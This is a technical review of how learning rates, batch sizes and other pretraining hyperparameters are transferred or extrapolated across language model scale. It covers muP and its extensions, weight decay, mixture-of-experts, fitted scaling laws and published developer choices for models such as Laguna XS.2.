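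u-muP also changes the embedding rule. Blake and colleagues found that the best embedding rate in muP models fell as width increased, and they made it proportional to 1/√n, so a rate of 0.008 at width 256 would become 0.002 at width 4,096. A u-muP model of width 2,048 then matched the loss of a muP model twice as wide, which they attribute mainly to this change. They offer no theoretical reason for it, and the best rule that Everett and colleagues found keeps the embedding rate constant.

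## Where does transfer by muP break, and how has it been repaired?

muP adjusts a model's settings only for width. Developers who scale up a model usually also add layers, enlarge the batch and train on more text, and each of these changes can move the best learning rate. Researchers have worked out further rules for them, and some now doubt the original explanation of why the width rule works.

### Depth

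Every extra layer adds another correction to the signal passing through a transformer. Rules for depth shrink each correction according to the number of layers L:

new signal = old signal + L^(−α) · correction

The exponent α can range from 0.5 to 1. At the start of training, the corrections are random and partly cancel, so L of them add up to about √L times the size of one. Any α below 0.5 would therefore let the signal grow with depth. An α above 1 would make the corrections too small for each layer to contribute its share of the learning. Depth-muP, an extension of muP by Greg Yang and colleagues, uses 0.5, which they expected to keep the features of different layers more diverse.

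Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1 and call the resulting rules CompleteP. Consider a layer with two weights, a and b, whose correction is a · b times the signal. If training changes both weights by δ, the correction changes by

(a + b) · δ + δ²

times the signal. To keep the model's total change the same at every depth, δ has to be proportional to L^(α−1). With α = 1, δ does not depend on depth, so the δ² term matters as much in a deep model as in a shallow one. With α = 0.5, going from 2 layers to 128 makes δ eight times smaller, and the δ² term becomes eight times smaller relative to the first term. The layer then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which researchers call lazy learning. Settings tuned on a shallow model, where both terms matter, may not suit such a deep one.

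The team tuned settings at a depth of 2 and used them to train models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings:

| | muP | α = 0.5 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Validation loss, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Average benchmark accuracy, 32 layers | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Average benchmark accuracy, 179 layers | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

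CompleteP used 11.8 percent less compute than muP at 32 layers, the most efficient shape found at this size, and 34.4 percent less at 179 layers. It also makes deep, narrow models more practical. With CompleteP, a model whose width was only 12 times its depth stayed within 1 percent of the optimum, whereas with muP, the width had to be about 39 times the depth. Narrow models suit hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time.

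Nobody retuned muP for the deeper models in this comparison, so a developer who retunes it at each depth would probably save less by switching to CompleteP. The comparison also included no sweep at 1.5 billion parameters to check the learning rate that CompleteP transferred.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) disagree about the exponent. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, learning rates transferred across depth with α = 0.5 as well as with α = 1, and the largest model in this test did slightly better with 0.5. The Apple team notes that Dey and colleagues, against their own recommendation, released code that gives every weight the same ε, the tiny constant in AdamW's denominator. Apple's models also normalize the vectors that attention compares, which makes training more stable, but transfer with α = 0.5 did not fail without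 this step. α = 1 is the safer choice because it transferred well in both studies, but the claim that no other value works may depend on details of the code.

### Batch size and training length

Apple's rules, called Complete(d)P, also cover batch size and training length. When the batch size is multiplied by k, the rules multiply the learning rate and weight decay by √k. Suppose the batch size quadruples but the amount of text stays the same, so the model takes a quarter as many steps. Averaging over four times as much text halves the noise in each gradient. In small batches, noise makes up most of the gradient, and AdamW divides by the gradient's typical size, so the useful part of each update doubles. Doubling the learning rate as well makes the useful part four times as large, which compensates for the missing steps.

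The random part of the updates also stays the same. It grows with the square root of the number of steps, so taking a quarter of the steps would halve it, and doubling the learning rate restores it. The total shrinkage from weight decay depends on the number of steps times the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient, so doubling the coefficient as well leaves it unchanged (¼ × 2 × 2 = 1). AdamW's running averages have to cover the same amount of text as before, which means a quarter as many steps.

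For training length, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Together, the two rules give:

| Change | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the batch size, same text | Doubled | Doubled |
| 4 times the text, same batch size | Halved | Halved |
| 4 times both | Unchanged | Unchanged |

When the Apple team increased the text and the batch size together, the best learning rate barely changed. An earlier formula by Johan Bjorck and colleagues has an exponent between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, compared with 0.5 in the square-root rule. For four times the text, these exponents would reduce the learning rate to between 66 and 38 percent of its old value. The Apple team expects its rules to fail for very large batches, and tested them with only one data set and one shape of learning-rate schedule,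 a cosine decay.

The best shape for the learning-rate schedule also depends on training length. In a comparison of 4,842 schedules on a 121-million-parameter model, the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. Each schedule divided the run into 16 intervals, and the learning rate either stayed the same or fell after each interval. A greedy tuner such as ordinary PBT would therefore miss the best long schedule.

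### Separate settings for each part of the model

muP uses one learning rate for every layer of the proxy model, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw little reason to expect the same rate to be best for all of them. They searched for separate settings in a model with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens. The settings were the learning rate, weight decay, initialization scale and three other AdamW settings for each of 13 types of module, such as the embedding or the attention weights, along with multipliers for the corrections at each depth. This gave 79 hyperparameters in total.

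Random search failed because a small increase in a learning rate could make training diverge. The rate at which this happened could differ by orders of magnitude between module types, and it also depended on the other modules' rates. If each of 13 learning rates independently had an 80 percent chance of being low enough, only about 5 percent of random trials would train successfully. Narrower search ranges would avoid most of these failures, but they tended to exclude the best settings. Standard Bayesian optimization also failed often, because its Gaussian process handled such abrupt changes badly.

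Away from the cliffs, the landscape had almost no false minima, so a search that kept making small improvements was likely to reach the best region. The team's method started from good settings and multiplied each by a random factor between a half and two. Any settings that did better became the new center. After 100 trials without an improvement, the range of factors shrank to between about 0.62 and 1.62. The search therefore spent most of its trials near settings that had already trained successfully. It did better than a version of CMA-ES that the team had adapted to run many trials in parallel.

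The search had a budget of 5,000 trials and took 6,730 GPU hours, although 99 percent of the improvement came in the first 3,168. The comparison was a random search of 2,048 trials with one shared value for each setting. At 50 million parameters, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. Most of the benefit came from giving each type of module its own learning rate. Also varying the rates by depth helped a little, and letting every layer's rate vary freely added almost nothing.

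The team then used the settings, without further tuning, in a training run with about 600 times the compute, and reports a 1.32-fold speed-up over transferred shared settings. The paper is inconsistent about this run. Its text describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, with 420 times the compute and a 27 percent speed-up, while captions in its appendix mention 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens. By either speed-up figure, much of the advantage seen at 50 million parameters had disappeared. The team does not know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or separate settings help large models less.

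Nobody repeated the search at the larger scale, which would have taken far too much compute, but the team measured the penalty for transferring a single shared learning rate to a 483-million-parameter model. A rate tuned on a 58-million-parameter model slightly raised the loss, while one tuned at 136 million parameters or more had almost no penalty. The 50-million-parameter proxy may therefore have been somewhat too small.

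### The dispute over why transfer works

Experiments have supported muP's transfer better than its theory. In 2024, Lucas Lingle found that muP gave good learning rates in most, but not all, of the cases he tried. Neither this result nor Everett and colleagues' success with other parameterizations showed which part of muP was responsible for the transfer.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, attribute most of it to weight decay. AdamW's updates make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, so the two eventually balance. From then on, each update changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient. Since muP divides the hidden layers' learning rate as the model gets wider, developers have to decide whether to change λ too. With standard weight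 decay they leave it alone. With independent weight decay they raise λ so that ηλ stays the same. For a model 16 times as wide, the hidden layers compare with those of the narrow model as follows:

| | Standard weight decay | Independent weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Weight decay coefficient | Same | 16 times |
| Relative size of updates at the start | 1/4 | 1/4 |
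| Relative size of updates after balance | 1/4 | Same |

muP's theory calls for relative updates of 1/4 throughout training, which standard weight decay provides. Yet four earlier papers, including the one on u-muP, had found that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues found the same in LLaMA-style models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, using learning-rate sweeps at full width. Without any weight decay, the results were somewhere in between.

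Their explanation is that the alignment assumption soon fails. Early in the LLaMA runs, at every width, updates came to line up with a layer's inputs no better than the weights did. One likely reason is that the weights come to consist mostly of past updates, so they line up with the inputs about as well as the latest update does.

Large batches also weaken the alignment between updates and inputs. The part of an update that comes from a given token lines up with that token's input, but the parts from all the other tokens push that token's output in more or less random directions. In a simplified model with random inputs, the random push is about √(B/n) times as strong as the aligned one, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the number of inputs to the layer. For the team's batches of about a million tokens and layers with 2,048 inputs, it is about 23 times as strong. Early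 in training, the updates still line up well because different tokens produce similar gradients, but this similarity fades.

These measurements are hard to reconcile with *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, which finds that alignment hardly depends on width. However, the account above predicts that the effect of width on alignment should depend on the batch size relative to the width.

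According to Kosson and colleagues, muP's lower learning rate is useful mainly as an extra warmup, because independent weight decay later cancels its effect. They tested this by removing muP's learning-rate scaling and adding an explicit warmup. A linear warmup over half the run transferred poorly. An exponential warmup that started at 1/16 of the usual rate for a model 16 times as wide could transfer well, but it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. muP with independent weight decay therefore remains a sensible recipe, even if the theory behind it is wrong about most of training. All these tests use pretraining loss to measure the effect of weight decay, but weight decay also affects how well a model responds to fine-tuning.

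Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, found that nearly all of muP's advantage came from a different part of the method, the embedding layer's learning rate. They compared muP with a version of standard parameterization in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/width. The two differ in four ways: the embedding layer's learning rate, the normalization layers' learning rate, the output layer's starting weights, and the scaling of attention. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these choices. Keeping the embedding's learning rate constant across widths in the standard version made training smooth and transfer about as good as with muP. Letting it fall with width in muP made training unstable again.

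To compare the quality of transfer, they fitted this formula to the loss at width n:

loss = L∞ + A · n^(−a) + ½ · C · n^c · (v − v∞ − B · n^(−b))²

Here v is the logarithm of the learning rate, and L∞ and v∞ are the limits that the best loss and the best v approach as width grows. The exponents a and b measure how quickly the best loss and the best learning rate converge, and c measures how the penalty for a wrong rate changes with width. A parameterization is judged by how well the formula fits, how low L∞ is, and the sum a − 2b + c. If this sum is negative, as it was for muP (−2.64), errors in extrapolating the learning rate matter less as models get wider. Weight decay improved the fit of the formula but made extrapolation less robust when training text grew in proportion to model size.

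Kalra and Barkeshli's experiment could not test whether reducing the hidden layers' learning rate as 1/width matters, because both parameterizations they compared do this. Their result therefore does not directly contradict Kosson and colleagues. It does suggest that when developers use one learning rate for the whole network and lower it for wide models, the greatest harm may come from an embedding that learns too slowly. Both groups also attribute much of muP's benefit to stability early in training.

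### Mixture-of-experts models and Muon

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Each layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, instead of one large block, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can therefore scale up the number and size of the experts as well as the model's width and depth.

*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extends CompleteP to mixture-of-experts models. The router's learning rate falls as 1/width, like that of an ordinary hidden layer. Doubling the size of each expert halves the learning rate and the starting weights of its second weight matrix. Adding experts requires no change, as long as each token uses the same fraction of them. The researchers do not expect settings to transfer when that fraction changes, because each expert's effective batch size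 changes with it. For example, each expert processes about a quarter of the batch if a token uses one expert in four, but only about a twelfth if it uses one in twelve.

The team tuned a model that uses 38 million parameters per token and ran sweeps on models with up to about 2 billion parameters in total. The best learning rate and initialization scale stayed nearly the same as width, depth, expert count and expert size changed. But these sweeps used only a billion tokens, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first half. The team also trained some models on several billion tokens with transferred settings. These models trained stably and reached lower losses than ordinary models that use as many parameters per token, but the team did not run sweeps to look for a better learning rate at that length.

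Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kakao, August 2026), instead increase the total number of experts as the model grows but keep the number each token uses constant, so each token uses a smaller fraction of them. They argue that muP's rules still apply because each expert's dimensions change only with width, not with the number of experts. They also use Muon, an optimizer that computes updates for whole weight matrices instead of scaling each weight separately. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid some of AdamW's difficulties because the alignment of its updates can stay low and constant throughout training.

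The Kakao team's first test increased the width eightfold and the number of experts from 16 to 128. The largest model had 30.7 billion parameters and used 3.6 billion of them for each token. The team tried nine learning rates at every size, training on 1.3 billion tokens. The same rate was best at every size with muP but not with standard parameterization. Most neighboring rates differed by a factor of two or three, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed. Because width and expert count grew together, the test also cannot show whether settings transfer when only the fraction of active experts changes. In a second test, on up to 100 billion tokens, the best rates for models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters stayed close together, but both drifted slowly downwards.

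The target model had 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them used for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The team fixed the batch size in advance to make good use of its GPUs and tuned only the learning rate. It trained a quarter-width proxy with 10.8 billion parameters at five learning rates, for about 500 billion tokens each. To avoid a separate run for every training length, it kept the learning rate at its peak and averaged recent checkpoints, which has a similar effect to decaying the rate. Every 10 billion tokens, it fitted a parabola to the losses and took the lowest point as the best rate. It then fitted a straight line to these estimates on logarithmic scales and extended it to 10 trillion tokens, which gave a rate of 0.000385. Finally, it used muP to adjust this rate for the large model's width.

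The full run used about 98 times the compute of the five proxy runs combined and had no loss spikes. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the finished model did better than two comparable open models trained with similar or more compute. The team calls this strong evidence for the predicted learning rate but acknowledges that a sweep at full scale was infeasible. The smooth run shows that the rate was not high enough to destabilize training, but a higher or lower rate might have given a better model.

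The extrapolation was also long. It extended the line about twentyfold, to 10 trillion tokens, from estimates that covered less than a doubling, from 255 to 502 billion. The line fitted those estimates closely (R² = 0.95), but they were not independent because they all came from the same five runs. Sweeps on models with up to 30.7 billion parameters supported the width rule, but the extrapolation to 10 trillion tokens depended on a formula fitted to small runs.

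## Can a formula fitted to small runs set the learning rate instead?

muP changes the rules of training so that the best learning rate should stay the same as a model grows. The alternative is to keep standard training, measure how the best rate moves across several small models, and fit a formula to that movement. The result is a hyperparameter scaling law. It can cover batch size and training length as well as model size, and developers don't have to change the model's code. But it has little theory behind it, so it works only if the trend continues beyond the runs that produced it.

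### From a grid of runs to a formula

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, needed settings for language models with up to 5 billion parameters, which they built to test a way of confining risky knowledge to removable parts of a model. They worked out the settings in four steps:

1. At 50, 100, 200 and 400 million parameters, train models with 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size, spaced by factors of two, using three random seeds for each.
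2. At each size, fit a curved surface to the losses: loss = a + b·x + c·y + d·x² + e·x·y + f·y², where x is the logarithm of the learning rate and y the logarithm of the batch size.
3. Take the lowest point of the surface, which may lie between the tested values, as the best pair for that size.
4. Plot the four best learning rates against model size on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Do the same for the batch sizes.

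The term e·x·y lets the best learning rate depend on the batch size. A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law, and the two lines were

learning rate = 0.311 · N^(−0.308)

batch size = 0.0000493 · N^0.799

where N is the number of parameters and the batch size counts sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each doubling of the model lowers the rate by 19 percent and enlarges the batch by 74 percent. At 5 billion parameters, the formulas give a rate of 0.00032 and a batch of about 2,750 sequences, or 2.8 million tokens.

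The grid took 144 runs. If each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the final models did, together they used about 30 percent as much compute as the single 5-billion-parameter run.

The lines fit closely (R² of 0.99 and 0.96), but each was fitted to only four points, and the largest target was more than 12 times the size of the largest model in the grid. Nobody ran a sweep at 5 billion parameters to check. The result also depends on the objective, and a different weighting might have put the minima elsewhere. Half of the score came from ordinary text and code, and the other half from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together made up 1 percent of the training data.

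### Why the published laws disagree

DeepSeek LLM, a 2024 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, expressed the learning rate and batch size in terms of C, the total compute of the training run. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's batch-size law as 0.2920 · C^0.3271. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues) used only N, the number of parameters, with sweeps on models of 5 to 108 million parameters.

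Other laws include D, the number of training tokens. Step Law (2025) predicts the learning rate from N and D, and the batch size from D. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also uses N and D for the learning rate, but fixes the batch at 4 million tokens. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, uses compute instead, as earlier laws did.

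| | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | Power of C | C^0.33 |
| Porian and colleagues | N^−0.36 | N^0.70 |
| Step Law | Powers of N and D | Depends on D |
| Zhou and colleagues, Shanghai | N^−0.22 · D^−0.35 | Fixed |
| Roland and colleagues | N^−0.31 | N^0.80 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Meituan | C^−1.34, or C^−0.50 for mixture-of-experts | Rises with the logarithm of C |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the laws are written in terms of the same variable. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 · N · D. The second and fifth laws assume about 20 tokens per parameter, so D is proportional to N, and C to N². Their batch sizes therefore grow as C^0.35 and C^0.40, close to DeepSeek's C^0.33. For the compute of the 5-billion-parameter model above, DeepSeek's law gives a batch of about 3.1 million tokens, compared with 2.8 million.

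The learning rates also need correcting for batch size. If D grows in proportion to N, the Shanghai law makes the rate fall as N^−0.57, much faster than the N^−0.31 and N^−0.36 of the other two laws. Its fixed batch size probably explains much of the difference, since the batch grows with the model in the other two. Under Apple's square-root rule, a batch growing as N^0.8 would raise the rate by a factor of N^0.4, which is more than enough to account for the difference.

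Even formulas with similar exponents can give very different learning rates. For a model with 108 million parameters, Porian and colleagues' formula gives 0.0047 and Roland and colleagues' gives 0.0010. The two teams used different data, architectures and optimizer settings, so a developer with a different setup cannot safely copy the constant from either formula.

One of those optimizer settings is β₂, which controls how far back AdamW averages squared gradients. Porian and colleagues found that the usual 0.95 was too low for batches of 128 sequences or fewer, because small batches give noisy gradients that need more averaging. They saw clear trends only after adding 0.99 and 0.999 to the sweep. Roland and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout and consider this the main reason their batch size grows faster.

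A law in N alone also ignores the length of training, although the Shanghai law lowers the best rate by 43 percent when the same model is trained on five times as much text. A law in C does better. It would set the same rate for a model four times as large trained on a quarter of the text, because the compute is the same, and the Shanghai law puts the best rate for that larger model only about 20 percent higher.

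The best batch size depends on training length too. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained models at a constant learning rate, small batches needed less text to reach a given loss early in training, but larger batches needed less later on. This contradicts the older theory of critical batch size, which implies that a smaller batch always needs less text. The team then trained a mixture-of-experts model with batches that grew from 2 to 6 million tokens, and its training loss stayed below that of a model with a fixed batch of 4 million.

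### Starting from a trained model

Developers often continue pretraining a finished model on new text, such as mathematics or code. A law for training from scratch doesn't apply directly, because the model has already learned some of what the new text contains. The Meituan team estimates how much from the model's initial loss on the new text. The team calculates the compute a new model would need to reach that loss by training only on this text, adds the compute planned for the continued run, and uses the total in its law.

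The team tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.9 × 10²³ operations. Its loss on the new text corresponded to only 7 × 10²⁰ operations, about one four-hundredth as many. The team added the 2.1 × 10²¹ operations planned for the new run, and the formula gave a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch of 768 sequences. The resulting model averaged 51.3 percent on a set of benchmarks. A rate ten times higher scored 47.6, and settings from a version of the formula that ignored the earlier pretraining scored 50.4. Smaller changes to the rate or batch scored 51.0 or 51.1. The formula therefore avoided bad settings, but these differences are too small to show that it found the best ones.

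Zhou and colleagues report that their method used 92.0 percent less compute than a grid search for this model, and 73.1 percent less for a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each grid search consists of nine runs on the target model, which few developers would do. The small runs took 8.15 × 10²⁰ operations, more than the 6.7 × 10²⁰ planned for the mixture-of-experts model's continued training. The method is therefore most useful for large models, or when several models can share one law.

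The small runs also covered a narrow range, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and batches from 64 to 256 sequences. The law gave batches of 768 and 1,600 sequences for the two target models, and its learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was half the lowest one tested.

### When the line bends

All the power laws above assume that the best learning rate follows a straight line on logarithmic scales. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, tested this on models with 22 to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The trend looked straight over short ranges but bent upwards at larger scales, so a line fitted to the smaller runs gave learning rates that were too low for the larger ones.

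Their explanation starts from the balance between AdamW's updates and weight decay that Kosson and colleagues described. In most layers, normalization makes the network's output depend on the direction of the weights, not their size. The effect of an update therefore depends on how far it turns the weights, which the researchers call the effective learning rate. This rate is proportional to the learning rate η before the weights reach balance and to √η afterwards.

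Longer runs need smaller turns. Halving the turn means dividing η by four once the weights are in balance, but only by two before then. Reaching balance takes roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. At a learning rate of 0.000015 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is about 330,000 steps, more than the 200,000 in the team's longest runs. Longer training lowers the best η, which means more of each run takes place before balance, so the best η falls more slowly than the line predicts.

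Fitting the line to the effective rate removed most of the bend. For the 707-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the researchers compared both kinds of line using short runs of the full-size model. The table shows how much more compute the model would need, at the predicted rate, to match the loss from the best rate:

| Compute for the fit, as a share of a full-scale sweep | 13% | 21% | 38% |
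|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to the learning rate | 17.0% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Line fitted to the effective learning rate | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The bend is therefore a serious problem mainly when the fit relies on very short runs. Short runs of the full-size model generally gave better predictions than full-length runs of smaller models. But even the fit with the shortest runs extrapolated only about twelvefold, less than the Kakao team did. The tests also did not cover Muon, the optimizer that team used.

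### Fitting against muP

Zhou and colleagues, the Shanghai team, made the most direct comparison between a fitted law and muP. They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained at seven learning rates. They kept the rate constant after warmup, so one run gave a usable loss at every training length. Each run covered about 120 billion tokens, and they extrapolated its loss curve to 500 billion with the formula L₀ + A · D^(−γ). They tested muP by searching learning rates and initialization scales on a 2-billion-parameter proxy, then applying published rules for experts, depth, weight decay and training length.

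They trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using each method to set the learning rate. At both sizes, the fitted rate led to higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. After a further 100 billion tokens with a decaying learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 percent on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2 percent with muP. On CMMLU, the scores were 42.8 and 40.6 percent.

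The best argument for fitting is a second experiment, in which the team searched for separate learning rates for the embedding, the output layer, the router and the hidden layers. The best separate rates were close to the shared one, and on the 4-billion-parameter model they produced almost the same loss curve. If one rate suits every part of a model, muP's separate rates are unnecessary. Apple's researchers did gain from separate settings, but they used a much larger search, and the gain shrank at larger scale.

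The same paper contains the best argument for muP. The team's models normalize the vectors that attention compares. With this step, the values inside a standard model did not blow up as its width increased. When the team removed the normalization, the attention scores grew with width, as muP's theory predicts. muP may therefore be much more useful for architectures without such safeguards.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the muP recipe fell short. The recipe combined several rules from different papers, and the team ran no learning-rate sweep on the 4- or 12-billion-parameter models. The Kakao team's sweeps, by contrast, favored muP over standard parameterization. muP also needs proxy models of only one size, while a fitted law needs several sizes.

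Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a list of results from an open project that trains language models, concludes that muP was "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". The entry gives no figures, so it is evidence of little more than one team's preference. Another entry reports that near-optimal AdamW settings stayed surprisingly stable across three setups, which would help explain why a simple rule was good enough.

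Developers can also combine the two methods, as the Kakao team did.

### How bad tuning distorts the best model size

Errors in tuning small models can affect the choice of model size as well as the learning rate, because developers use small runs to set both. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.88. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the growth at about C^0.5 and used that result to choose the size of a model called Chinchilla. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 7.6 times as large under the first law but only 3.2 times as large under the second.

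Porian and colleagues reproduced the first result and then corrected the setup one step at a time, using over 900 training runs on models with up to 901 million parameters. After each correction, they predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget:

| Setup | Exponent | Best size, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 787 billion |
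| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Tuned rate, batch size and β₂, without decay | 0.50 | 77 billion |

The first correction changes how the researchers counted compute, and the others change hyperparameters. The original warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At small compute budgets, that was roughly as long as the best training run or longer, so small models had to train on extra text to get past it. The batch size, fixed at about half a million tokens, left the small models with only a few hundred updates.

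Correcting these mistakes lowered the loss substantially for small budgets but only slightly for large ones, which changed the slope of the line and therefore its prediction for a budget thousands of times larger. Chinchilla's budget would have trained a 3-trillion-parameter model on only about 33 billion tokens, compared with about 1.3 trillion for a 77-billion-parameter model.

Tuning the other settings brought the exponent to 0.50 with no learning-rate decay, whereas matching the decay to each run moved it only from 0.60 to 0.57. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the earlier team's decay was the cause. The tuning sweep took about as much compute as a typical experiment to fit a law for model size.

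## Which pretraining choices do developers credit to search rather than convention?

Some developers now publish which settings of a large model came from fitted laws, transfer or small experiments. *The Llama 4 herd*, Meta's April 2025 announcement of a family of mixture-of-experts models, describes MetaP, a technique for setting important hyperparameters such as each layer's learning rate and initialization scale. Meta reported that the chosen values transferred well across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens. Apple's Complete(d)P covers the same four kinds of scaling, and Apple published its rules and tests. Meta described MetaP in only two sentences, with no formula, proxy size, objective or comparison with another method. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Meta used transfer for Llama 4, but very weak evidence of how well the transfer worked.

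Other developers have published more. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two coding models, Laguna M.1 with 225.8 billion parameters and the later XS.2 with 33.4 billion. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) covers a model built for the Russian company's Alice AI assistant, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. The table compares some of their decisions with those for Kakao's 155-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon. An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a design and compares the results.

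| Developer and model | Decision | How they made it | Objective or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Each layer's learning rate and initialization | Transfer (MetaP) | Not given |
| Poolside, Laguna XS.2 | Learning rate | Fitted law, then rounded down | Loss |
| Poolside, Laguna XS.2 | Schedule | Small ablations | Loss, reusable checkpoints |
| Poolside, Laguna XS.2 | Attention design | Small ablations | Efficiency, benchmark scores |
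| Poolside, Laguna XS.2 | Data mixture | Automated search | Weighted benchmark scores |
| Poolside, Laguna M.1 | Data mixture | Designed by hand | Document quality |
| Yandex, Alice AI | Learning rate and batch size | Fitted law | Validation loss |
| Yandex, Alice AI | Architecture | Small ablations | Loss, benchmark scores |
| Kim and colleagues, Kakao | Learning rate | muP and a fitted law | Validation loss |
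| Kim and colleagues, Kakao | Batch size | Fixed in advance | GPU efficiency |
| Kim and colleagues, Kakao | Attention design | Adopted from other large models | Less memory |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Size of Muon's updates | Rescaled | Reuse of AdamW learning rates |
| SmolLM3 | Learning rate | Short trials, then judgment | Loss, stability |
| K2-Horizon | Batch size | Small trials | Training and validation loss |

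Every learning rate in the table came from transfer, a fitted law or a sweep. Batch size and architecture depended more on hardware, earlier models and ablations that people planned one at a time. Developers can run searches without publishing them, so a company's absence from the table is no evidence about how it chooses its settings.

### The learning rate of Laguna XS.2

Poolside trained models of four sizes at six learning rates, compared them at five training lengths, and fitted this law:

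learning rate = 10^4.488 · N^(−0.464) · D^(−0.266)

N is the number of parameters that each token uses, and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling N lowers the learning rate by 28 percent, and doubling D lowers it by 17 percent. XS.2 uses 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 0.00032. The small runs used batches of about 8 million tokens and XS.2 used batches of 24 million, so Poolside multiplied the rate by √3, which gave 0.00055. The team chose 0.0005 to leave a small safety margin.

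The extrapolation in model size was short, because the largest small model used 2.2 billion parameters per token. But XS.2 trained on about sixty times as many tokens as the longest small run, which used 480 billion. With that gap, an error of 0.05 in the exponent of D would change the predicted rate by about 23 percent, more than twice the safety margin. A second fit with slightly different exponents gives the same rate for XS.2, which is somewhat reassuring about the regression, but both fits assume that the trend stays straight far beyond the data.

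The factor of √3 was a convention, taken from a standard rule for Adam and related optimizers, but XS.2 was trained with Muon. Poolside rescales Muon's updates to work with AdamW's usual learning rates, which makes the rule more plausible, but the sweeps could not test it because they all used one batch size. Without the factor, the learning rate would have been about 40 percent lower.

Poolside also tried the law on Kimi K2, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The law gives a learning rate of 0.00035, and Moonshot used 0.0002. Poolside calls this result suggestive rather than a validation. Even a match would be weak evidence unless someone had shown that 0.0002 was close to the best rate for Kimi K2.

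Yandex found no explicit learning-rate formula other than Poolside's in the technical reports it reviewed. It lists the formula's prediction for its own model as 0.00016, which appears to be a mistake. Poolside's N counts only the parameters that each token uses, about 3 billion in Yandex's model, so the formula gives about 0.0007. It gives 0.00016 only if N is the model's total of 80 billion parameters.

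### Schedules, batch sizes and architecture

XS.2 inherited much of its design from M.1. When Poolside's researchers reviewed that design, they found some decisions they had never deliberately made. They made four changes to the architecture and schedule after ablations on a smaller model.

M.1's learning rate declined along a cosine curve, while XS.2 held its peak rate for 70 percent of training and then decayed it. Poolside made this change mainly because researchers can reuse a checkpoint from the constant phase, continuing it with several data mixtures and giving each one a short decay. Lower loss was a weaker reason, since constant-rate runs that weren't carefully tuned sometimes did worse than tuned cosine runs in Poolside's ablations.

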